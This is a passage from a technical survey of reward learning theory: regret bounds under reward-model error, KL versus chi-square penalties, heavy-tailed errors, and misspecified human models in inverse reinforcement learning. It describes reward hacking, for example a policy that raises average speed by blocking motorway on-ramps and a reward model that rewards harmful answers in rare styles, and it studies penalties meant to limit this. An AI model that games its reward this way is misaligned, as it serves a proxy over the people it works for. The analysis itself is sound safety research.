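The positive result is that every distribution giving some probability to every state and action is safe if ε is small enough. For unpenalised optimisation, it is sufficient that

ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range of policy values / range of R*) × (smallest data probability) × L

This condition cannot be weakened by more than a factor of √2. It depends on the smallest data probability because the reciprocal of that probability is the largest density ratio any policy could have. For a single choice with γ = 0, a smallest probability of 0.0001 and an allowed regret of 10%, the average error must be below 0.0007% of the reward range. A task with a million state-action pairs has a smallest probability of at most one in a million, so the requirement is at least a hundred times stricter.

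The exact set of safe distributions is a polytope, defined by linear inequalities in the data probabilities. Computing these inequalities requires knowing the true reward and the environment, but the canteen example is simple enough to work out. Suppose the data follow the person's habit of 50% curry, 30% noodles and 20% salad, and L is 0.5, which makes only curry acceptable. The smallest average error that can mislead the assistant is 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.153, which comes from overestimating noodles by 0.51. Any estimate with an average error below 0.153 therefore leads to curry, whereas the general formula guarantees this only below 0.065. The estimate from the 20 lunches has an average error of 0.24, so neither condition guarantees that it leads to curry.

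The negative result is that, for a fixed ε, a data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the data give total probability less than ε to the states and actions it visits. Suppose the true reward is raised to its maximum value at all of those states and actions. The bad policy is then optimal for the altered reward, because no policy can do better than receiving the maximum at every step. The alteration is never larger than the full range of the reward and affects less than a fraction ε of the data, so the average error, as a fraction of that range, stays below ε.

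Lukas Fluri's summary gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers. Harmful answers can come in many styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some styles will be very rare in training, and the model can wrongly reward one of them without noticeably raising its average error. With enough styles, this can happen with any dataset. If at least 1/ε bad policies visit entirely separate parts of the state-action space, the data must give at least one of them a probability of ε or less. For ε = 0.001, 1,000 such policies are enough, and collecting the data differently only changes which of them is rare.

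Adding a penalty does not remove the problem. Suppose again that the data cover everything, and that the penalty is smallest at a reference policy that is not already optimal for the penalised true reward. A small enough error then guarantees that the optimised policy has less regret than the reference. But for any fixed ε and penalty weight, a data distribution is unsafe if it gives a low enough probability to the states and actions of a deterministic worst policy. The threshold is ε/(1 + C), where C depends on the environment, the penalty and L.

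A KL penalty shows how C enters. With weight λ, the optimal penalised policy on a single menu is proportional to the reference probability times exp(R̂/λ). Suppose the reference policy picks the shark with probability 0.0001, and the shark is worth 1 less than the other dishes, which are all equally good. An unpenalised assistant picks the shark once the service overestimates it by 1, which adds 0.0001 to the average error. With λ = 1, the service must overestimate the shark by 12.4 for the assistant to pick it 90% of the time, which adds 0.00124. This is about 12 times as much average error as without the penalty, but still tiny. If the reference probability were one in a million, the same 90% chance would require an added average error of only about 0.000017.

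Fluri and colleagues prove a version for language models trained on comparisons, with a KL penalty. If, for every prompt, the reference model gives a low enough probability to some bad answer, the data it generates are unsafe. They measure the error in predicted choice probabilities. That error can't exceed 1, even when the error in the reward is large enough to overcome any fixed penalty.

These theorems show that low test error alone cannot certify a policy, but they don't establish how often training produces a reward function that has low test error and still leads to a high-regret policy. A network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in a hundred styles may well penalise them in a new style too. Lukas Fluri, summarising the work, acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case and calls the results weak evidence that current alignment methods are not ready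 for high-stakes use.

### Penalising departure from the data

A penalty can remove the chosen policy's coverage from the bound if it grows at least as fast as the possible error. Suppose the assistant maximises E_π[R̂] − λχ²(π‖μ). Its choice π̂ scores at least as high as any comparator π, so

Regret against π ≤ E_π̂[D] − E_π[D] + λχ²(π‖μ) − λχ²(π̂‖μ)

Write x for √χ²(π̂‖μ). The chosen policy contributes at most εx − λx², which is never more than ε²/(4λ). Therefore

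Regret against π ≤ ε√χ²(π‖μ) + λχ²(π‖μ) + ε²/(4λ)

The second term is the loss caused by holding the assistant back from a good policy, and the third is the remaining overestimation. With the best λ, the total is 2ε√χ²(π‖μ).

In the shark example, ε is 0.1. If the best dish makes up a quarter of the data, always ordering it has a χ² of 3. Adding a penalty lowers the bound from about 10 to 0.35. The penalty is a form of pessimism, because the assistant gives up some inferred reward where the data are sparse.

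Huang and colleagues prove a bound of this type for Bradley–Terry comparisons. It is of order e^(2B)·√(C/n), apart from factors for the reward range and the size of the policy class, where B is the largest true reward, C is the comparator's coverage coefficient and n is the number of comparisons. The bound assumes that the policy class contains the optimal penalised policy and that the rewards implied by the class are bounded. The penalty does not remove the exponential dependence on the reward range. The best λ also depends on C, which is unknown for the best policy. Setting λ without knowing C gives a guarantee proportional to C instead of √C.

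The same algebra works for a KL penalty, with σ in place of ε. For the shark, σ is much larger than ε (2.33 compared with 0.1) because a rare, large error barely affects the standard deviation but strongly affects the average of exp(tD). With the best λ, the KL guarantee is about 4, compared with 0.35 for chi-square.

The policy can also move much further from the data with a KL penalty alone than with one that combines chi-square and KL. Huang and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and B, the combined penalty keeps π/μ below a constant times 1 + B/λ. With KL alone, the ratio can reach the order of exp(B/λ). For B = 1 and λ = 0.1, 1 + B/λ is 11 and exp(B/λ) is about 22,000.

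An example with four options illustrates the consequences. The reference policy picks a safe option half the time, each of two rare options with probability 1/(2n), and a filler option the rest of the time. The safe option has reward 0.5, one rare option has reward 1, and the other rare option and the filler have reward 0. With n comparisons, there is a constant probability that neither rare option appears, and maximum likelihood may then assign the reward of 1 to the wrong rare option. For n = 100 and λ = 0.1, the KL-penalised policy picks the worthless rare option 60% of the time and loses 0.30 relative to the safe option. The combined penalty reduces these figures to 3% and 0.03. Tuning λ separately for each penalty still leaves a loss of about 0.08 with KL and 0.02 with the combination.

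*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also finds KL strictly worse than chi-square in the worst case, though the difference is small if the candidate policies cannot move far from the reference.

Some results, like that of Wu and colleagues, measure regret on the KL-penalised objective. According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for learning this objective from a fixed dataset on a single menu. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) proves that sequential tasks need no separate coverage assumption if the reference policy collected the data, because the penalty itself limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference. But converting either result to ordinary regret again adds the reward lost to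 the penalty, which is up to 9.2λ if the best dish has a reference probability of 0.0001.

### The two penalties in experiments

Huang and colleagues compared their algorithm, χPO, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons and implicitly uses a KL penalty. DPO's formula contains the logarithm of the density ratio π/μ, and χPO adds the ratio itself to that logarithm. The team trained a billion-parameter model to summarise text, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. The table shows win rates averaged over three runs.

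| λ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference is within the noise in the first row, which is a standard setting for DPO. In the other rows, χPO tolerates long training and a small λ much better. Part of that advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same λ, where χPO's penalty is stronger. The results are good evidence that χPO is easier to tune, but weak evidence that it produces a better model once both are tuned.

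Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different assumption about the reward. They require only that the proxy reward have a correlation r > 0 with the true one over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives less true reward than the base policy. Let G* and Ĝ be the gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

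G* ≥ (1/r) × [ Ĝ − √((1 − r²) × χ²(π‖base)) ]

One can prove this by writing the standardised proxy as r times the standardised true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an uncorrelated remainder with variance 1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the remainder's average under π is at most √χ². In the canteen, with the person's habit as the base policy, r is 0.71. If the assistant always orders noodles, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.20 per lunch relative to the habit, and the actual loss is 0.17. If the right-hand side were positive, the assistant would be guaranteed to have improved on the habit, but calculating it requires a value for r.

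The theorem uses occupancy measures because small changes in behaviour can accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum improvement. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, a penalty on action probabilities is the same as a penalty on occupancy measures.

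They tested both methods in five environments. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy is average speed, and the unpenalised policy raises it by blocking motorway on-ramps. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
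|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-square on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-square on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

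For glucose, applying the penalty to occupancy instead of actions mattered far more than the choice of divergence. Chi-square was clearly better in the gridworld, but for the language model its lead of 0.13 was smaller than the variation between KL runs. When the penalty applied to states alone, KL did better than chi-square in both the traffic and pandemic simulations. The best weights were chosen using the true reward, which a real user could not do.

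### When errors have heavy tails

The KL bound fails completely if large errors are not rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential exp(−tx) with t > 0. They prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, the gain in average true reward over the base policy goes to zero as the KL divergence does.

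The construction makes huge errors slightly more common. For example, if the error exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for every x ≥ 1, the construction gives errors above a threshold t a total probability of 10/t and scales down the probabilities of the other errors.

| Threshold t | New probability | Increase in average error | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

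Raising the threshold keeps the gain at 15 while the KL divergence falls towards zero. But the chi-square divergence rises, so a chi-square penalty would rule these policies out. Such a penalty still requires the squared error to have a finite average, which it does here.

With light tails, a small KL divergence does limit the gain from errors. If the true reward and the error are also independent, the KL-penalised policy's weight exp(R̂/λ) factors into one weight for the true reward and one for the error. If both have a standard normal distribution, the average of each rises by 1/λ, so a weaker penalty always gives more true reward. Kwa and colleagues state this result for light-tailed errors in general, but it holds only if exp(R̂/λ) has a finite average for every λ. Errors with an exponential tail don't meet this condition, although they count as light-tailed under the paper's definition.

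Independence requires more than an error that averages zero at every level of true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal, and the error is zero unless the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores never moves the average true reward far, because almost all the highest scores come from true rewards between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average as 0, though it works out as 1. If the errors were normal and independent of the true reward, the average would grow without limit.

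To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences looked approximately normal, as did the larger model's scores on 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring input they found 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These tests suggest light tails, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that true performance falls when optimisation goes too far. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the error depends on the true reward.

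Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which includes KL and a function of chi-square as special cases:

D_α(π‖μ) = (1/(α − 1)) × log E_μ[(π/μ)^α]

The Rényi divergence D_α approaches KL as α approaches 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. By Hölder's inequality, a limit on D_α for some α > 1 bounds the policy's average error if the absolute error raised to the power α/(α − 1) has a finite average under the data. Many heavy-tailed errors meet this condition. For errors that exceed t with probability at most 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K sets the scale and θ below 1 means heavy tails, Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds how far optimisation can inflate the reward. They also show that generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score inflates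 the reward by an amount that grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ). For n = 1,000, this expression is 2.6 with normal tails (θ = 2) and 48 with θ = 0.5. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences designed to fool the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the inflation more than KL did and kept the proxy closer to the reward treated as true.

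## When demonstrators do not behave as the model says

The bounds on data assumed that the person follows the Boltzmann formula. Suppose instead that the long curry queue often puts the person off. Their rewards are unchanged, but they choose curry 39% of the time, noodles 41% and salad 20%, instead of the usual 50%, 30% and 20%. An assistant that trusts the formula with β = 1 infers that noodles have a reward 0.05 higher than curry, so it orders noodles and the person loses 0.51 in reward a day, however long the record is.

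Let p(a|s) be the person's actual choice probabilities and q_θ(a|s) the assumed model's probabilities under reward parameters θ. The true parameters are θ* and the inferred ones are θ̂. The error in the human model is KL(p‖q_θ*), the divergence of the person's choices from the model's at the true reward. For the queue, it is 0.031. We can't detect this error from the record alone, because the model at θ̂ reproduces the person's choices exactly. Hong and colleagues ask how far θ̂ can be from θ* when the model error is small.

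### A tiny model error that ruins the estimate

When actions are continuous, a small error in the human model puts no useful limit on the error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model, any dataset and any ε > 0, one can construct a person whose KL divergence from the model is below ε in every state and for every reward, but for whom the reward inferred with that model is badly wrong.

Suppose a diner pours an amount a of chilli sauce, between 0 and 1, and the reward is θa with θ between −1 and 1. The assistant sees one pour of 0.9. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the most likely parameter is θ = 1, so the assistant concludes that the diner loves chilli. In fact θ is −1 and the diner dislikes it. The diner follows the Boltzmann model, except that if θ = −1 they are three times as likely as the model predicts to pour an amount within 0.00005 of 0.9. This quirk makes 0.9 the peak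 of their distribution, and an analyst who knew about it would correctly infer θ = −1. But the KL divergence between the diner's behaviour and the model is only about 0.00008, because the quirk affects such a narrow range. Making the range ten times narrower cuts the divergence by about a factor of ten without changing the wrong inference.

The general construction puts one such window around every recorded action. For n actions, windows of width proportional to ε/n keep the divergence below ε. The theorem's lower bound on the squared parameter error is half the squared width of the parameter set, but the argument supports only a quarter, because an estimate in the middle of an interval is within half the interval's length of every parameter in it.

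The construction needs continuous actions because each single point then has zero probability, so the density around it can change a lot while the KL divergence stays close to zero. This can't happen with a menu of three dishes, where noodles can't tie with curry unless the KL divergence reaches the 0.026 calculated earlier.

The quirk also has to occur at exactly the actions that were recorded. Hong and colleagues exclude unlucky datasets by requiring every recorded action to be the person's most likely one, but when actions are continuous, even the most likely action can be very rare. This diner pours an amount inside the window about once in 5,000 lunches, and on nearly every other day the record would look like that of someone who dislikes chilli. Hong and colleagues accept that the construction is adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice. The construction rules out a guarantee that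 holds for every dataset, but not one that holds on average.

### A bound under strong log-concavity

Such an average guarantee is their main result. They assume that the choice model is strongly log-concave, meaning that −log q_θ(a|s), as a function of θ, curves upwards at least as much as (c/2)‖θ‖² in every direction, for some c > 0. Let M be the average of KL(p‖q_θ*) over the states the person visits. The theorem states that, averaged over datasets,

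‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) M

With unlimited data this has a short proof. Let L(θ) be the average of −log q_θ(a|s) over the states the person visits and the actions they take there. Maximum likelihood picks the θ̂ that minimises L, so strong convexity gives

L(θ*) ≥ L(θ̂) + (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖²

L is a cross-entropy, so it equals the entropy of the person's choices plus the KL divergence from those choices to the model. At θ*, that divergence is M. At θ̂, it is at least zero, so L(θ̂) is at least the entropy. Subtracting the entropy from both sides leaves the bound M ≥ (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖².

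Only the assumed model has to be log-concave. Hong and colleagues also assume this of the person, which would be much harder to check. The proof also shows that one can subtract from M the misfit that remains at θ̂. The factor 2/c can't be improved in general, because M is approximately half the curvature times the squared error when a person behaves exactly as the model would at a nearby θ̂.

In the canteen, each dish has its own reward and the rewards sum to zero. The value of c is at least 0.23 over the rewards between the true and inferred ones. The bound on the parameter error is therefore √(2 × 0.031/0.23) = 0.52, and the actual error is 0.40.

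The published proof uses a different argument, and its last step has a gap. It applies strong convexity to both the person and the model, and arrives at M minus the average over the data of log(p_θ̂/q_θ̂), where p_θ̂ describes how the person would choose if their reward were θ̂. The proof equates this average with KL(p_θ̂‖q_θ̂), which is never negative, and drops it. But the actions in the data come from the person with reward θ*, so the average isn't a KL divergence and can be negative. Suppose the person picks curry 60% of the time, the fitted model also gives 60%, and the same person with reward θ̂ would pick it 40% of the time. The average is then −0.081, while the KL divergence in the proof is +0.081. The average is zero or negative whenever the model fits the data perfectly, so dropping it is unjustified when the fit looks best.

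There is a separate problem with finite samples. Hong and colleagues define θ* as the unique minimiser, on the recorded data, of the loss under the true human model. With a correct model, the bound then says that any record gives exactly the right reward. The original 20 lunches show otherwise, because there the person did follow the formula and the assistant still ranked noodles first. An honest version adds an estimation term. The estimate can't be further from its large-sample limit than the slope of the sample loss at that limit divided by c. For independent choices from one menu, with features of length at most 1, the slope has a typical size of at most β/√n, so

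‖θ̂ − θ*‖ is typically at most √(2M/c) + β/(c√n)

In the canteen, the second term adds only 0.03 to the 0.52 when there are 20,000 lunches. Actions in a sequential task are not independent, so they may carry less information than the same number of independent actions.

### From parameters to regret

Hong and colleagues analyse the error in the inferred reward but not the performance that results from optimising it. They argue that performance cannot be bounded without knowing the test environment, because people infer rewards to optimise them in new environments, and the dynamics of some environments amplify small differences between the inferred and true rewards.

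This is too pessimistic when the reward is linear. Suppose R*(s, a) = θ*·φ(s, a), where the feature vector φ has length at most 1. The reward error at any state and action is then at most ‖θ̂ − θ*‖, and the basic inequality with its horizon factor completes the chain:

Regret ≤ 2‖θ̂ − θ*‖/(1 − γ) ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) √(2M/c)

For a single lunch, γ is 0 and the bound is 1.04. Using √2 instead of 2 as the distance between the features of two different dishes reduces the bound to 0.73. The actual loss is 0.51.

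In a sequential example with γ = 0.9, c = 0.2 and true parameters of length at most 1, the values of any two policies differ by at most 20.

| Average model error M | Bound on parameter error | Bound on regret | Share of the maximum, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 20 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 6.3 | 32% |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 3% |

The table assumes unlimited data. With a finite record, the estimation term goes in before multiplying by 2/(1 − γ).

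This chain does not depend on the dynamics of the task where the assistant acts, as long as γ and the limit on the features stay the same. An adversarial environment can still make the loss large relative to what is at stake, for example if all policies have nearly equal value under R*. It can also cause a larger loss if the reward isn't smooth in its parameters, because a small error in θ may then produce a large error in R̂. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure does not account for this possibility.

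### What makes c small

For Boltzmann choice from one menu with linear rewards, the curvature of the loss in a given direction is β² times the variance of the features in that direction under the model's choice probabilities. The constant c is the smallest curvature over all directions and all allowed θ. In the simplest case, two options differ by 1 in a single feature and the reward gap lies between −1 and 1.

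| β | Worse option chosen at a gap of 1 | c | Bound on error in the gap, if M = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.0025 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 2.4 | 8% | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0045 | 2.1 |

The bounds in the top and bottom rows are uninformative, since the error can't exceed 2 anyway. They are weak because near-random choices barely depend on the reward and near-perfect choices barely vary. A high β also makes rare slips count as large model errors. If the model predicts that the person will pick the worse option 0.005% of the time and they pick it 1% of the time, M is 0.044, and the analyst infers a gap of 0.46 when the true gap is 1.

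More features also make c smaller. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the variances in d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/d and c is at most β²/d. With 1,000 features and β = 1, the bound keeps the parameter error below 1 only if M is below 0.0005. If the options never differ in some direction, c is zero and the bound is infinite.

In sequential tasks, the loss may not even be convex. Hong and colleagues informally describe log-concavity as requiring that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it can't become more attractive again. They give a natural exception in a 3 × 3 grid, where moving up from the centre is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. As θ rises, a Boltzmann person there moves up often, then less often, then often again.

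The corrected proof helps here because it needs only the average loss to be strongly convex, not the loss at every state and action. In the model that uses soft action values, with linear rewards, β = 1 and correct beliefs about the dynamics, the log-probability of an action is its soft value minus the soft value of the state. Over a whole discounted trajectory, these differences sum on average to θ·(expected features) − V_soft(s₀; θ). The soft value of the starting state is convex in θ, so the average loss is convex even if the loss for some individual actions is not. For strong convexity, the person must also be in a situation where their actions give information about every direction of θ.

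### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Two corollaries replace M with the size of a specific bias. In both, the person and the model choose by soft action values with β = 1, and the person computes theirs with a wrong belief or a different discount factor. Let |A| be the number of actions and R_max the largest absolute reward. If the person's beliefs about where actions lead differ from the model's by at most Δ in L1 distance, then

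M ≤ 2|A| R_max Δ/(1 − γ)²

One such bias is the illusion of control, where people underestimate how random their environment is. If instead the person discounts by γ_h and the model by γ_m,

M ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ_m − γ_h| / ((1 − γ_m)(1 − γ_h))

These bounds are loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.01, M could be as large as 8. For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.899, the limit on M is 0.79. Hoeffding's lemma gives a tighter limit, half the squared error in the action values. In the discount example this is 0.03, even when the soft values include the entropy bonus, which the published proof omits. The lemma also implies that, for small biases, the error in θ̂ shrinks in proportion to the bias rather than to its square root.

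Hong and colleagues tested both biases in three 8 × 4 gridworlds. An agent tries to reach a goal whose unknown reward is set to 3, while avoiding lava. It can also settle at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and 30% of its moves go in an unintended direction. A person who underestimates that percentage heads for the distant goal too readily, while a short-sighted person prefers the waypoint. They computed the state distributions exactly, without sampling error. In every grid, a small divergence between person and model came with a small error in the inferred goal reward. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did. In the grid where the reward error rose fastest as the belief got worse, the divergence also rose fastest.

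The other experiments used the game Lunar Lander, where the unknown parameter is the horizontal position of the landing pad. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft or had stopped training early. The results had the same pattern.

To collect human data, Hong and colleagues had 10 people play a version with discrete controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues pooled the recordings, trained a policy to imitate them and treated it as the true human policy. They then moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy, and the error in the pad's position fell as the model improved.

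These results suggest that a small model error is unlikely to cause a sudden failure in ordinary cases, but the tests were undemanding. Each had one unknown parameter within a known range. In the human experiment, the assumed model moved straight towards the policy treated as true, whereas a real attempt to improve a human model may fix one bias and miss another. None of the experiments measured regret. The team says the experiments show that many natural biases satisfy log-concavity, but plotting reward error against divergence doesn't test that condition.

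### The case for high sensitivity

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They treat a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. Let f be the assumed model and g the way the person really behaves. Then f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

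1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance is also at most ε.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g are not the same function.

The first condition is that the analyst's estimate is always close to the true reward. Closeness is measured by a STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways.

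Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model is ε-robust exactly when the person always acts as the model would for some reward within ε of the true one. If ε is zero, the model is robust only to a wrong β, as their longer paper shows. Except in a single choice between two actions, a model that assumes perfect choice is not robust to anything when ε is small, because rewards with the same best policy can rank the other policies differently.

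They then show that small changes in behaviour always lead to small errors in the reward exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous model has this property. For example, the person who barely cares about lunch chooses each dish with a probability within 0.2 percentage points of one third, and would still do so if all their rewards changed sign, although the STARC distance between the two sets of rewards is 1.

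Requiring rewards to have a fixed size doesn't help if the size includes potential shaping, since one can add the same large shaping term to both rewards. The longer paper acknowledges that the proof shows a problem only for rewards close to zero. Setting a lower limit on the size that remains after removing shaping and redistribution does help. If the rewards are also bounded and the model is Boltzmann with known dynamics, a small enough change in behaviour can cause only a small STARC error.

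The results on wrong parameters look worse still. If the assumed discount factor differs from the person's at all, no model that ignores potential shaping is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, except in environments where actions make no difference. The same holds for models that ignore S′-redistribution when the assumed dynamics are wrong. All the standard models ignore both potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. It is a large error, but orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

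As an example of the discount result, suppose a person can walk straight to a meeting or stop at the canteen on the way. Entering the canteen gives a reward u, and leaving it one step later gives v, so the stop is worth u + γv. The person's γ is 0.90, but the analyst assumes 0.91. The person is indifferent to stopping if u = 900 and v = −1,000, and also if both signs are reversed. At γ = 0.91, the stop is worth −10 under the first reward and +10 under the second, and the distance between the two rewards is 1. Because both rewards produce the same behaviour, the analyst must give the same estimate for both, and that estimate is at least 0.5 from one of them. This remains true however close the two discount factors are, as long as they differ.

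Assuming the wrong dynamics has the same effect. Suppose "chef's choice" gives a reward of 500 when it brings curry and −500 when it brings noodles. A person who believes the odds are even values it at 0, but an analyst who assumes a 51% chance of curry values it at 10. Skalse and Abate also describe a grid where each move goes straight or slips diagonally to one side or the other, each with probability 1/3. Rewards of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal average to 1, so a person on that grid behaves as if moving right were good. On a grid without slipping, the same reward makes moving right bad.

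### Why the conclusions differ

The two sets of theorems are compatible. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring reward error by Euclidean distance, assuming that a single reward fits the data best, and leaving log-concavity largely unexamined, all of which affect the conclusion.

The choice of distance matters because STARC ignores scale. If the canteen rewards are divided by 1,000, so that u is 0.9 and v is −1, the STARC distance between the two opposite cases is still 1, but the stop is worth only −0.01 or +0.01. When rewards are bounded, the absolute value of the stop in this example shrinks as the error in the discount factor shrinks. A bound on absolute regret can therefore be small while the worst relative error stays large.

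The class of rewards matters even more. Skalse and Abate let u and v take any values. Under the assumed model, all pairs with the same u + 0.91v produce the same behaviour, so the loss is flat along that line and c is zero. The bound of Hong and colleagues is then infinite and gives no guarantee. If the analyst instead knows that u is zero, only v is unknown. When a person values the stop at 0.90v, the analyst then infers 0.90v/0.91, an error of 1.1%. The experiments of Hong and colleagues similarly have one parameter and no freedom to shape the reward.

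Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards might avoid their negative results, but point out that the restricted class must contain the true reward. If v is 1 and queueing makes u −0.2, the person values the stop at 0.70. An analyst who assumes that u is zero infers v = 0.77. This error is much larger than the one from the wrong discount factor, and it would remain even if the discount factor were correct.

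The guarantees also differ in what they average over. Hong and colleagues consider one true reward and the states its owner visits, while Skalse and Abate require accuracy for every reward in the class, so a single bad pair causes failure. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data and list a probabilistic version as future work. They also report that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found large reward errors in experiments with wrong human models, and smaller errors as the models improved. These findings are consistent with both papers, since continuous improvement on typical rewards doesn't rule out failure on the worst ones.

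The papers agree more about new environments than their conclusions suggest. The longer paper proves that with unrestricted rewards, even a correct human model can't guarantee that an inferred reward will work under different dynamics or a different discount factor. Shaping and redistribution terms that cancel in the original task may not cancel in the new one. This result makes precise the concern that kept Hong and colleagues from bounding regret. The linear chain above avoids this problem only because c > 0 makes the person's behaviour reveal every direction of θ, including directions that don't affect the best policy in the original task.

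## When preference labels do not follow the assumed model

Comparing two finished trajectories requires no planning, so a person's false belief about the dynamics can distort their demonstrations without affecting their comparisons, as Ghosal and colleagues point out. Comparisons have other weaknesses, because the usual model assumes a known β, one reward function shared by all labellers, and judgements that depend only on the options shown.

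### A wrong β

When there is only one kind of comparison and each option's reward is a free parameter, assuming β̂ instead of the true β only multiplies the inferred reward gaps by β/β̂, so the best option stays the same. If something else fixes the scale of the reward, using the wrong β̂ can change which option appears best.

Under a KL penalty with weight λ, assuming β̂ = 0.5 when β is 1 doubles R̂, which is equivalent to halving λ. The assistant then moves further from the data than the analyst intended. If β̂ is too high, the assistant stays too close to the data.

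A bounded class of rewards can also fix the scale. Suppose a delivery service scores dishes on taste and healthiness, and knows that a customer's two weights are positive and that their squares sum to 1. The true weights are 0.8 for taste and 0.6 for healthiness. With β = 1, the customer chooses a dish that is one unit tastier and otherwise identical in 69% of comparisons. A service that assumes β̂ = 2 infers from this a taste weight of only 0.4, and therefore a healthiness weight of 0.92. It then picks one unit of healthiness over one unit of taste, and the customer loses 0.2 in reward.

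When an assistant learns from several kinds of feedback, a single β̂ can be right for one kind and wrong for another. Suppose the canteen's customer compares curry with noodles from photographs, at β = 1, and noodles with salad by tasting them, at β = 2. An assistant that assumes β̂ = 1 for both correctly infers a reward gap of 0.51 between curry and noodles, but doubles the gap between noodles and salad from 0.41 to 0.82. If salad has reward 0, noodles have a true reward of 0.41, and "chef's choice", which brings curry or salad with equal probability, has a higher expected reward of 0.46. The assistant estimates 0.82 for noodles and 0.67 for "chef's choice", so it orders noodles.

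A prior matters mainly when data are scarce. Suppose the assistant starts out 90% sure that curry beats noodles by 1 and gives the remaining 10% to the reverse. The person then picks noodles once, which multiplies the odds in favour of noodles by exp(β̂). At β̂ = 1 the odds rise to 0.3 and the assistant still orders curry. At β̂ = 3 they rise to 2.2 and it switches to noodles. If curry really is better and the true β is 1, the person still picks noodles 27% of the time. An assistant with β̂ = 0.1 learns too slowly. If noodles really are better, it switches only after the person has picked them 22 more times than curry, compared with 3 more times at β̂ = 1.

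### Why overestimating β does more harm

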